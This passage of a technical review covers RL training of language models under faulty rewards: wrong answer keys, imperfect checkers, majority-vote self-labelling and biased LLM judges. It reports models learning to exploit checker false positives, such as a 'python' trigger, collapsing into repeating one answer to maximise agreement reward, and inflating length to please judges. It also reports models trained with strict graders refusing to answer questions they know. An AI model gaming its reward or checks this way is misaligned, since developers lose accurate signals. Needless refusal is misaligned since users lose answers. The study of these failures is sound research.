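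This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. If GPT-5 Pro listed a wrong answer as correct, the only effect was to discard a problem needlessly. Missing a correct answer would matter more, because any correct answers still in the set would make the harm look smaller than it is. The first twenty suggest that this may have happened, since a random twenty would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time if the true share were 16.4%.

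### How the harm grows with the share of wrong labels

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels and compared it with a version trained on correct ones. The version trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a version rewarded just for boxing an answer. In the original study, wrong labels had beaten the box reward by ten points, probably because some of those labels were correct.

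The team also mixed wrong and correct labels in different proportions. With 10% wrong labels, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. They found no safe level of error. The models' reasoning also became shorter. On AIME problems, it averaged 1,343 tokens after training on clean data and 932 after training on wrong labels alone.

The model trained entirely on wrong labels did slightly better than the base model when each had a single attempt, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For *k* above 1, the model trained on wrong labels fell up to 6.1 points below the base model, while training on clean data expanded the range. A user who sees one answer per question would miss this damage, but it matters for further RL, which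 can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces.

### Why a model easily matches its own mistakes

Suppose the right answer to a question is 40. Of a model's sixteen rollouts, four reach 40, eight make the same slip and reach 45, and the other four scatter. The effect of RL depends on which number is in the key:

- If the key says 40, the four correct rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73.
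- If it says 45, because the model itself supplied the label, half the rollouts earn the reward. Those eight get +1 and the correct ones get −1.
- If it says 733, no rollout matches. All sixteen get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

A model already tends to produce the wrong labels it wrote, so it often earns the reward for repeating them, and training makes the mistake more likely. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward during training was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, and the model's output became less varied. They call this a "confirmation bias loop". A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse run was going better.

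Random wrong labels do less damage as long as enough correct ones remain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a smaller Qwen model averaged 35.9% on six benchmarks after training on clean labels, 34.6% when 60% of the labels were random and wrong, and 31.2% when 90% were. But when Zhu and Kang replaced every label with a random number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. No correct labels remained to outweigh the accidental matches between answers and labels, and GRPO gives a very large advantage to a single matching answer in a group of sixteen.

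The model clearly learned errors from the wrong labels, and the harm grew with training. On wrong labels alone, performance peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, whereas on clean labels it kept improving until about step 600. Zhu and Kang write that training "entrenches" the model's errors, but they did not test whether the errors would persist if the model were then trained on correct labels.

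In these experiments, the researchers set the labels before training began and did not change them. In a later case, models produce new pseudo-labels as they train, so the answer key can get worse.

### Human errors in a database dataset

Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and gives a reward if the results match. Many reference queries are wrong, partly because the questions are ambiguous and the right query depends on details of the data.

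The team took 600 random training items. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled any disagreement. They corrected 372 items, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and, separately, on the corrected ones. An independent group had corrected 161 of the 498 items in the test set. All five models scored lower after training on the original items than on the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

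These losses are about as large as those from the all-wrong mathematics labels, even though 38% of the BIRD items needed no correction. Human errors can therefore do serious harm too, although the comparison doesn't show that they are worse than a model's, since the tasks, models and amounts of data all differ. Human annotators can make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by always forgetting to remove duplicate rows, and a model can learn to do the same. A model's own labels carry an added danger because they match its existing mistakes from the start, while a human annotator's mistakes may or may not match them.

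The BIRD results also counter the objection that the mathematics experiments depend on the peculiarities of one small Qwen model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the objection applies widely.

### When the key is right but the checker is wrong

A checker is a program that compares an answer with the key or runs tests on it. It can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). For example, if the key is 1/3, a crude checker may reject the equivalent answer 12/36.

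Programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers in one audit were correct, and that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Checkers accept wrong answers less often, but one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Software tests, by contrast, tend to err by accepting incorrect code.

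False negatives mainly waste correct answers, but false positives are more dangerous if the model can learn to produce them. Egashira and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, altered a checker so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model that scored 85.6% when trained with the normal checker ended at 0.6% with the altered one. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The rate of false positives before training is therefore a poor guide to the eventual damage, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to produce it.

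### Correcting the reward with statistics

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a way to train with an imperfect checker if its error rates are known. Let $R^*$ be the true reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $\tilde R$ the reward that the checker gives. If $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate, the checker's average reward is

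$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0.$$

Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 1.29 for an accepted answer and (0 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect checker would give.

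GRPO's normalization within each group removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, including the correction, so Cai and colleagues have to bypass that step. They also offer a variant, the forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. A small language model estimates this rate by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. With a real rule-based checker, the variant raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

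The formula assumes that the error rates are the same for every question and answer. A wrong key breaks this assumption because the checker rejects every right answer to that question, so $\rho_1$ is 1 and the factor $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ becomes $-\rho_0$, which is zero or negative. But a developer who doesn't know which keys are wrong has to use average rates. With the rates above, the correction rescales the two rewards but still gives the wrong answer that matches the key a higher reward (1.29) than the right answer (−0.14).

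Cai and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. If $w$ is the weight that the method gives a rollout and $G$ the change to the model that would make that rollout more likely, errors that depend on an answer's content leave behind a bias of

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, G \mid R^*).$$

This covariance is zero if, among equally correct answers, the checker's errors are unrelated to the answers' content. If the checker tends to accept wrong answers with a certain feature, training repeatedly reinforces that feature.

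In their own test of uneven errors, they set the false-positive rate at 20% and the false-negative rate at 5% for ordinary answer formats and 45% for unusual ones. The forward correction reached an average of 31.9%, against 17.6% without correction. But even for the unusual formats, $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ was 0.35, so right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones. In a harder test, Zhu and Kang made half the labels wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rate. It brought no consistent improvement, and neither did four other modifications of GRPO. All five methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

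### The case that imperfect checkers are good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and swapped passes and fails for every rollout in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of the score after clean training. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are quite uncertain. At 20%, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

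Reversing a whole group's rewards turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, the same factor as for single verdicts flipped at random. When $p$ is 20%, training still pushes in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for unequal error rates, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its analysis, a model learns more slowly while $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ is positive, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below zero. The paper's experiments on programming tasks agree, although false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same value of $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$.

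This is good evidence that developers don't need to worry about every grading error. A flaky test that sometimes fails a working program will probably do little harm. But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up. If a question comes up ten times with a 20% error rate, about eight of the grades push the model towards the right answer and two push it away, whereas a wrong answer key pushes it away all ten times. Plesner and colleagues say their experiments do not model such persistent blind spots. Gupta and Joshi explain most of the dispute in the same way, because the optimistic studies mainly tested random flips, while Zhu and Kang tested labels that followed the model's own errors.

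Tolerance for reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

A developer therefore needs to know what kind of errors a checker makes, as well as how many, and the training run may not reveal this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. Rechecking only rejected answers, as Cai and colleagues do, cannot find them either. Moya and colleagues instead audit some answers for correctness and use the results to adjust training. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only part of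 the output reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The adjustment must outweigh the checker's pressure towards the errors, and the audits need a source of truth other than the faulty checker.

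## Models that take their own majority answer as correct

Auditing a checker requires some correct answers, and for many problems nobody has any. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues proposed training on such problems with the model's own majority vote as the answer key. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It works as follows:

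1. The model writes many answers to a question, often 32 or 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one, which becomes the pseudo-label. ("Majority" here means the largest group, even if it is less than half.)
3. Every rollout that ends in the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other rollout earns 0.
4. An RL update makes the rewarded rollouts more likely.
5. The updated model votes again the next time the question comes up, so the label can change during training.

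### Early gains, and why voting often works

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report that training with majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. Some of this gain may not come from the votes, since Qwen models also improved when a coin flip set the reward. But Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500.

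Majority voting works when a model's wrong answers are spread out enough that none is as common as the right one. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over twenty different numbers. Each wrong number appears in only 3.5% of attempts, so the right answer nearly always wins a vote among 64 attempts, even though most of them are wrong.

Even a wrong pseudo-label can produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose 6 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 24 each give a different wrong answer. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, but the other 24 still correctly earn 0. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "lucky hit" effect in *TRUER*, and it makes the overall accuracy of the rewards misleading. In one of their training runs, more than 94% of rewards were correct at both the start and the end. But by the end, 82%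 of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, which teach a model to repeat its mistakes.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting can entrench a mistake. For example, a model might give the right answer to a question with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.50. Each update doubles the weight of the majority answer, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

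| | Right answer | Leading wrong answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After one update | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| After two | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| After three | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Real updates are much smaller, but they also reward whichever answer is ahead, making it more likely. If the right answer had started at 0.50 and the wrong one at 0.30, the same arithmetic would have raised the right answer to 0.89.

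The damage could also persist after majority voting stops. After ten such updates, a group of sixteen rollouts would include the right answer less than 1% of the time. Even if a developer then obtained the correct answer key, GRPO would almost never have a correct rollout to reinforce.

Collecting more votes does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues analyse a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability $\rho$ and $m$ rollouts vote. The chance that the vote differs from the answer the model gives more often is at most

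$$e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}.$$

With 256 votes, the majority answer is wrong at most 0.6% of the time when $\rho = 0.6$ and at least 99.4% of the time when $\rho = 0.4$. Extra votes reduce the effect of chance, which makes the majority label more likely to be correct when the model is usually right and more likely to be wrong when it is usually wrong.

Wrong majorities are more common on harder problems. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), a vote of 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, but on only about a sixth of the rest. Liao and colleagues found that accuracy after training on votes also fell with difficulty, from 95.0% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 47.0% on the hardest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026),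 the majority on a complex problem may reflect a systematic bias, or correct solutions may be too varied to form the largest group.

### Sudden collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, each version was about twice as accurate as the original model. On two of the training sets, training with majority answers matched the best results of training with the true answers.

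On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply. The model now wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal because the reward measures only agreement among the model's answers. A model that always answers 7 gets the full reward, and giving the same answer every time may be easier to learn than solving mathematics problems.

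Judging from the reward formula, a model in this state would probably be hard to retrain, though an experiment is needed to confirm this. Even if rewards were based on the true answers, nearly every rollout would earn 0, so GRPO would have almost nothing to reinforce. A penalty for drifting from the original model would still pull it back, but Shafayat and colleagues used such a penalty, with the same coefficient as R1-Zero (0.001), and it did not prevent the collapse.

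Wang and colleagues documented another collapse, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer approached 100%, but almost all the pseudo-labels remained wrong and accuracy fell to zero. The model started at only 0.8%, so it had little accuracy to lose. A more worrying result is that the same model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

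Such failures are a minority. Wang and colleagues tried ordinary voting with five models on six tests. In their table, accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four. Training collapsed before the end in the other three. Their curves also show that a model can lose some correct answers in a successful run. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on MATH-500 overall, but ended up solving only about 90% of the problems its initial majority vote had got right.

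### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The table of doubling probabilities treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every question, and each update combines many questions. Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong majority answers therefore do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions.

To test this, the researchers compared the update that majority voting produces with the one that the true answers produce. An update is a list of changes to the model's parameters, and the cosine between two updates measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For every response, the researchers stored a compressed gradient, the change to the parameters that would make that response more likely. This let them calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same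 responses.

Two updates based on true answers already differ if they come from different questions. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the cosine between such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. When the researchers replaced one of the two with a voting update, the range was almost the same, 0.36 to 0.83. They then corrected for the random differences between batches with

$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

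where $X$ is the cosine between a voting update and a true-answer update on different questions, $Y$ the cosine between two true-answer updates and $Z$ the cosine between two voting updates. The result was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model. Within the margin of error, voting and true answers moved the models in the same direction on average.

A question's own label hardly affects what the model learns about that question. At practical batch sizes, the label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers, and the other questions in the batch account for the rest. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. The update that included all those wrong labels was still expected to raise the model's accuracy on 82% of those questions.

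Random errors also grow more slowly than a consistent signal. If 100 wrong votes each push one unit in an unrelated direction, their combined push is about 10 units, but if they all push the same way, it is 100. Let $B$ be the number of questions in a batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with wrong votes. Let $\rho_g$ measure how closely the true-answer gradients for different questions align and $\rho_e$ how closely the voting errors do, with $s_g$ and $s_e$ for their typical sizes. If $R$ is the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the true-answer update, then

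$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, about what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.21 in a batch of 256 questions and 0.04 in a batch of 10,000. If the errors align as closely as the true gradients do, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 questions and 0.30 with 10,000, and no batch size brings it below 0.30. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the voting errors were no more aligned than the gradients from a random reward.

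The researchers checked this explanation by giving Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses different kinds of faulty reward.

| Reward | Share of responses graded wrongly | Corrected cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, with about 20% of grades flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with about 20% of grades flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
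| True answers, with about 30% of grades flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | not applicable | −0.42 |

(Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.) The length-based flips marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They turned the update far from its correct direction, although the same number of random flips did no damage. This strongly supports the view that a consistent bias in a grader matters more than its error rate.

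### How far the reassuring result extends

Although individual updates were similar, training on votes worked less well than training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with votes and, separately, with true answers. On MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes mainly made the model's single answers match the majority answers it would already have produced before training.

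Training also corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original vote was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training. Almost none of them were in the training set, so a method that treats each question in isolation could not have produced this result.

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to work when errors are specific to individual questions, batches are large and varied, and the current model supplies the labels. Labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate but produced far less of the update that training on true answers would give. Voting should fail when a misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors build up. Even in the short voting run, errors accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would.

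These conditions help explain the collapses. In the AIME 2025 run, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the same 30 questions 240 times, so every wrong majority answer could be reinforced many times. Repetition is a less likely cause of the collapse on DAPO. At 16 questions per step, the usual number in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, 600 steps would cover only 9,600 of the 17,398 problems. But a batch of 16 is small, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 40 or 50 questions. And once a model begins to give the same answer to unrelated questions, its errors have something in common and may stop cancelling out.

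The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. Wilson and colleagues show that many wrong votes are harmless early in training on varied questions. Their runs stopped long before the 400 to 600 steps at which the DAPO run peaked, and they did not analyse the sharp rise in randomness in their own voting run after step 15. Their result also doesn't show that Zhu and Kang's all-wrong labels are harmless, because that data had no correct labels to outweigh the errors.

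### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

Some researchers try to make voting safer without using new evidence. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and penalises unlikely answers. This should reduce errors from narrow votes. But the method can't identify a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, and it may penalise a correct answer that is rare.

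Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when a vote is close. Their method also stores the model's responses to a question the first time they are unanimous, and trains on them again if a later vote gives a different answer. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 comparisons. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, the model that had fallen to 10.9% under ordinary voting reached 45.3% with this method. But on AIME 2025, both models that had collapsed under ordinary voting also collapsed with this method. Storing unanimous responses could even preserve a wrong majority, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to identify one without outside supervision.

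### Remedies that bring in outside evidence

Liao and colleagues use a second language model to turn each rollout into a short Python program. The model is told to recompute the answer from the question instead of trusting the rollout's reasoning. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as more than one vote, typically five.

In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer and 10 are right. Ordinary voting gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each of the 10 correct ones −1.13. Each rollout that the programs confirm gains four extra votes. If they confirm two of the wrong rollouts and six of the right ones, the right answer wins by 34 votes to 26, and the correct rollouts are rewarded instead.

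This method beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons in the main experiment. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.8%, though the test has only 30 problems, so the gain equals 1.5 problems. The clearest result came from logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, where a solver can check each solution exactly. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on votes and 78.5% after training on checked votes.

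The check's accuracy depends on the model that writes the programs. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was right about 73% of the time, so Liao and colleagues give extra votes to confirmed rollouts instead of discarding every unconfirmed one. A 0.5-billion-parameter verifier gave worse results than ordinary voting. It often wrote a program that only printed the rollout's answer, so the check could add votes for the model's own mistakes without any independent evidence.

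Shen and colleagues instead train a grader, which they call a rectifier, on a limited set of questions with known answers. These questions are separate from the ones used to train the main model. The rectifier's training emphasises the two cases in which voting fails: the majority answer is wrong, or a minority answer is correct. During RL, the frozen rectifier checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common. If it rejects both, no rollout receives a reward.

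The rectifier reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 under voting to 3,365, measured on 92,160 responses from one training run. It rewarded 73.1% fewer wrong answers but left more correct answers unrewarded. Final accuracy was higher than with ordinary voting in all nine combinations of model, test and rectifier. For example, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.4% on a set of AMC problems, compared with 56.1% under ordinary voting. This closed 38.5% of the gap between training on votes and training on true answers.

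In one case that Shen and colleagues followed through training, the rectifier kept rewarding a correct minority answer until it became the majority, while under ordinary voting the wrong answer kept the most votes. But the rectifier still accepted 18.4% of the wrong answers in one test after its own training, down from 52.1% before. If it repeatedly rejects both leading answers, the model may never recover the right one.

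To decide when to stop training, Shafayat and colleagues also recommend checking accuracy on a small labelled sample and keeping the version of the model from before the collapse. Developers could use the same sample to detect correct answers becoming rarer, by measuring how often they occur. In the illustration with doubling probabilities, the right answer's share falls from 30% to 7% in three updates, but a group of 32 rollouts would still include it 89% of the time. A developer who checked only whether any attempt succeeded would notice little change at a stage when a correct reward could still reverse the trend.

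## What a model learns from an LLM judge's mistakes

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Medical advice and essays have no such answer, so developers often use an LLM judge to grade them. They can also use one for factual questions that have no answer key. A judge may have knowledge that the model in training lacks, but it also makes mistakes and has its own biases.

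### Known biases of LLM judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge's errors from its biases. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to tell which answer is better. It is biased when something unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, systematically changes its verdict.

To measure bias, the team took pairs of answers that people had ranked and changed an irrelevant feature, usually to the advantage of the worse answer. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Three of the biases they tested, and one they did not, come up often in research on judges:

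- **Position bias** is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. When the better answer moved from first to second place, Qwen3-8B reversed 45.8% of its correct verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 reversed 7.9%.
- **Length bias** is a preference for longer answers. OpenAI's o4-mini reversed 30.5% of its correct verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11.2%.
- **Authority bias** is a preference for answers that cite sources, whether or not the citations support them. The figures were 20.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
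- **Preference for its own outputs** leads a judge to favour answers that it wrote itself. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses the term "family bias" for a preference for any model from the judge's own family.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect related to the last of these. Labelling an answer as the work of an outdated model, such as GPT-2, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score for it by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. The answer stayed the same, so the stated author affected the score, but this doesn't show that a judge prefers its own writing.

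The reversal rates reflect some inconsistency as well as bias. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, and this larger imbalance is much stronger evidence of bias.

Some biases also look smaller when a judge scores one answer at a time. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a few extra explanatory phrases raised the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by only about 0.16 points, and added citations raised them by about 0.02. One reason the same biases look larger when a judge compares two answers is that it has to pick one, so even a small shift in its assessment can reverse the verdict. Unfavourable cues had larger effects than favourable ones in all seven judges tested. For example, a note that most reviewers had found an answer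 unhelpful lowered Llama's score for it by 1.56 points.

### How training magnifies a slight bias

GRPO also compares answers with one another, so a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives the four longer ones 0.72 and the four shorter ones 0.70. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the longer answers get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. The advantages would be the same if the judge had given the longer answers 1 and the shorter ones 0.

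*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that training with several of the judges it tested made a model's answers much longer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, with one of five judges scoring its answers against a rubric. Training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge raised the share of medical answers that reached about 4,000 characters, roughly the limit in that test, from 4% to 97%.

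The score on the test fell from 0.266 to 0.208. Much of this loss probably came from answers being cut off before they finished, because models trained with any of the five judges beat the untrained model in a test with a higher length limit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, penalizing length cut the average answer by more than half and slightly raised the score.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's false positives, because GRPO reinforces any wrong answer that the judge rewards. A long or confident style may raise rewards on many questions, whereas a wrong name that the judge accepts helps with only one.

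### An experiment with 814 training runs

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a grader's verdicts affect a model's behaviour on new questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and always 0.5 for "I don't know". Runs normally used 750 training questions and lasted 120 steps, so each question came up about five times.

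If the grader accepts a model's answer with probability $p$, answering earns an average reward of $p$, so it earns more reward than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.5. The model should therefore learn to answer when the grader is more likely to accept its answer than reject it. With a perfect grader, this happens when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but a faulty grader may accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

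The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They received a question and an answer, but no reference answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Yue and Vance set a threshold for accepting answers. At 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers, so Llama hardly learned to say "I don't know". It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

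The researchers raised the acceptance threshold to teach the model to abstain. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted an answer only if it gave that answer a probability above roughly 0.98, and only about 35% of the untrained model's answers passed.

A judge this strict must reject many correct answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$, the share of right answers that it rejects is at least

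$$1-\frac{A}{\rho}.$$

About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepted 35% of all the answers must have rejected at least 58% of the right ones. The threshold determines how many right answers the judge rejects, and the judge's probability estimates determine which ones.

### Verdicts on single answers mostly stay with their questions

Models often memorised wrong answers that the grader had accepted, but this rarely affected their answers to other questions. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones, about the rate expected by chance. With real judges, about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

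The models picked up these answers from their own attempts. If an untrained model gave a particular wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, that became the model's final answer in 21–26% of cases when the grader accepted it and in 0.5% when the grader did not.

Correct verdicts on single answers hardly carry over to new questions either. The researchers compared each trained model with its untrained version, which wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where those answers disagreed most. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than their untrained versions, while models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points higher. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer per hundred new questions, so training mainly taught the models to act on their own uncertainty.

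The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance cite work by Chenyu Zhou and by Haosen Wang in which models learned to exploit a judge's false accepts. Yue and Vance's own results suggest that such an exploit spreads if it relies on a feature many answers can share, such as length.

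### Doubt about a kind of question spreads

One set of 750 training questions included 17 that asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but Qwen3.5-9B, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because the 96% probability it gave that answer was too low to accept at that setting.

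Yue and Vance then asked the models for the capitals of 270 former states that were not in the training data. Llama had known 187 of these capitals before training. Afterwards it replied "I don't know" to 98% of these questions, including those about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but to only 1% of questions about 65 present-day countries. Qwen2.5-7B refused to name 82% of the former-state capitals it had known and 4% of the present-day ones.

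Under GRPO's formula, a single verdict can cause this. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the right capital and one is "I don't know". The refusal gets an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts the capital, but +2.65 if the judge rejects it, in which case training makes the refusal much more likely.

Strictness alone caused part of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained models with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, until these models abstained as often as those trained with strict judges. Llama then declined to name 50% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B declined to name 19%.

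The researchers isolated the effect of the twelve training answers by building graders that copied a judge's other rejections and setting the verdicts on these twelve by hand. One grader copied Qwen3.5-9B at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused an average of 5% of the new former-state capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. The ranges over three runs were 0–13% and 79–100%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

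Rejecting only some of the answers can be enough to make a model refuse far more often. With a grader that copied a strict Mistral judge, Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve.

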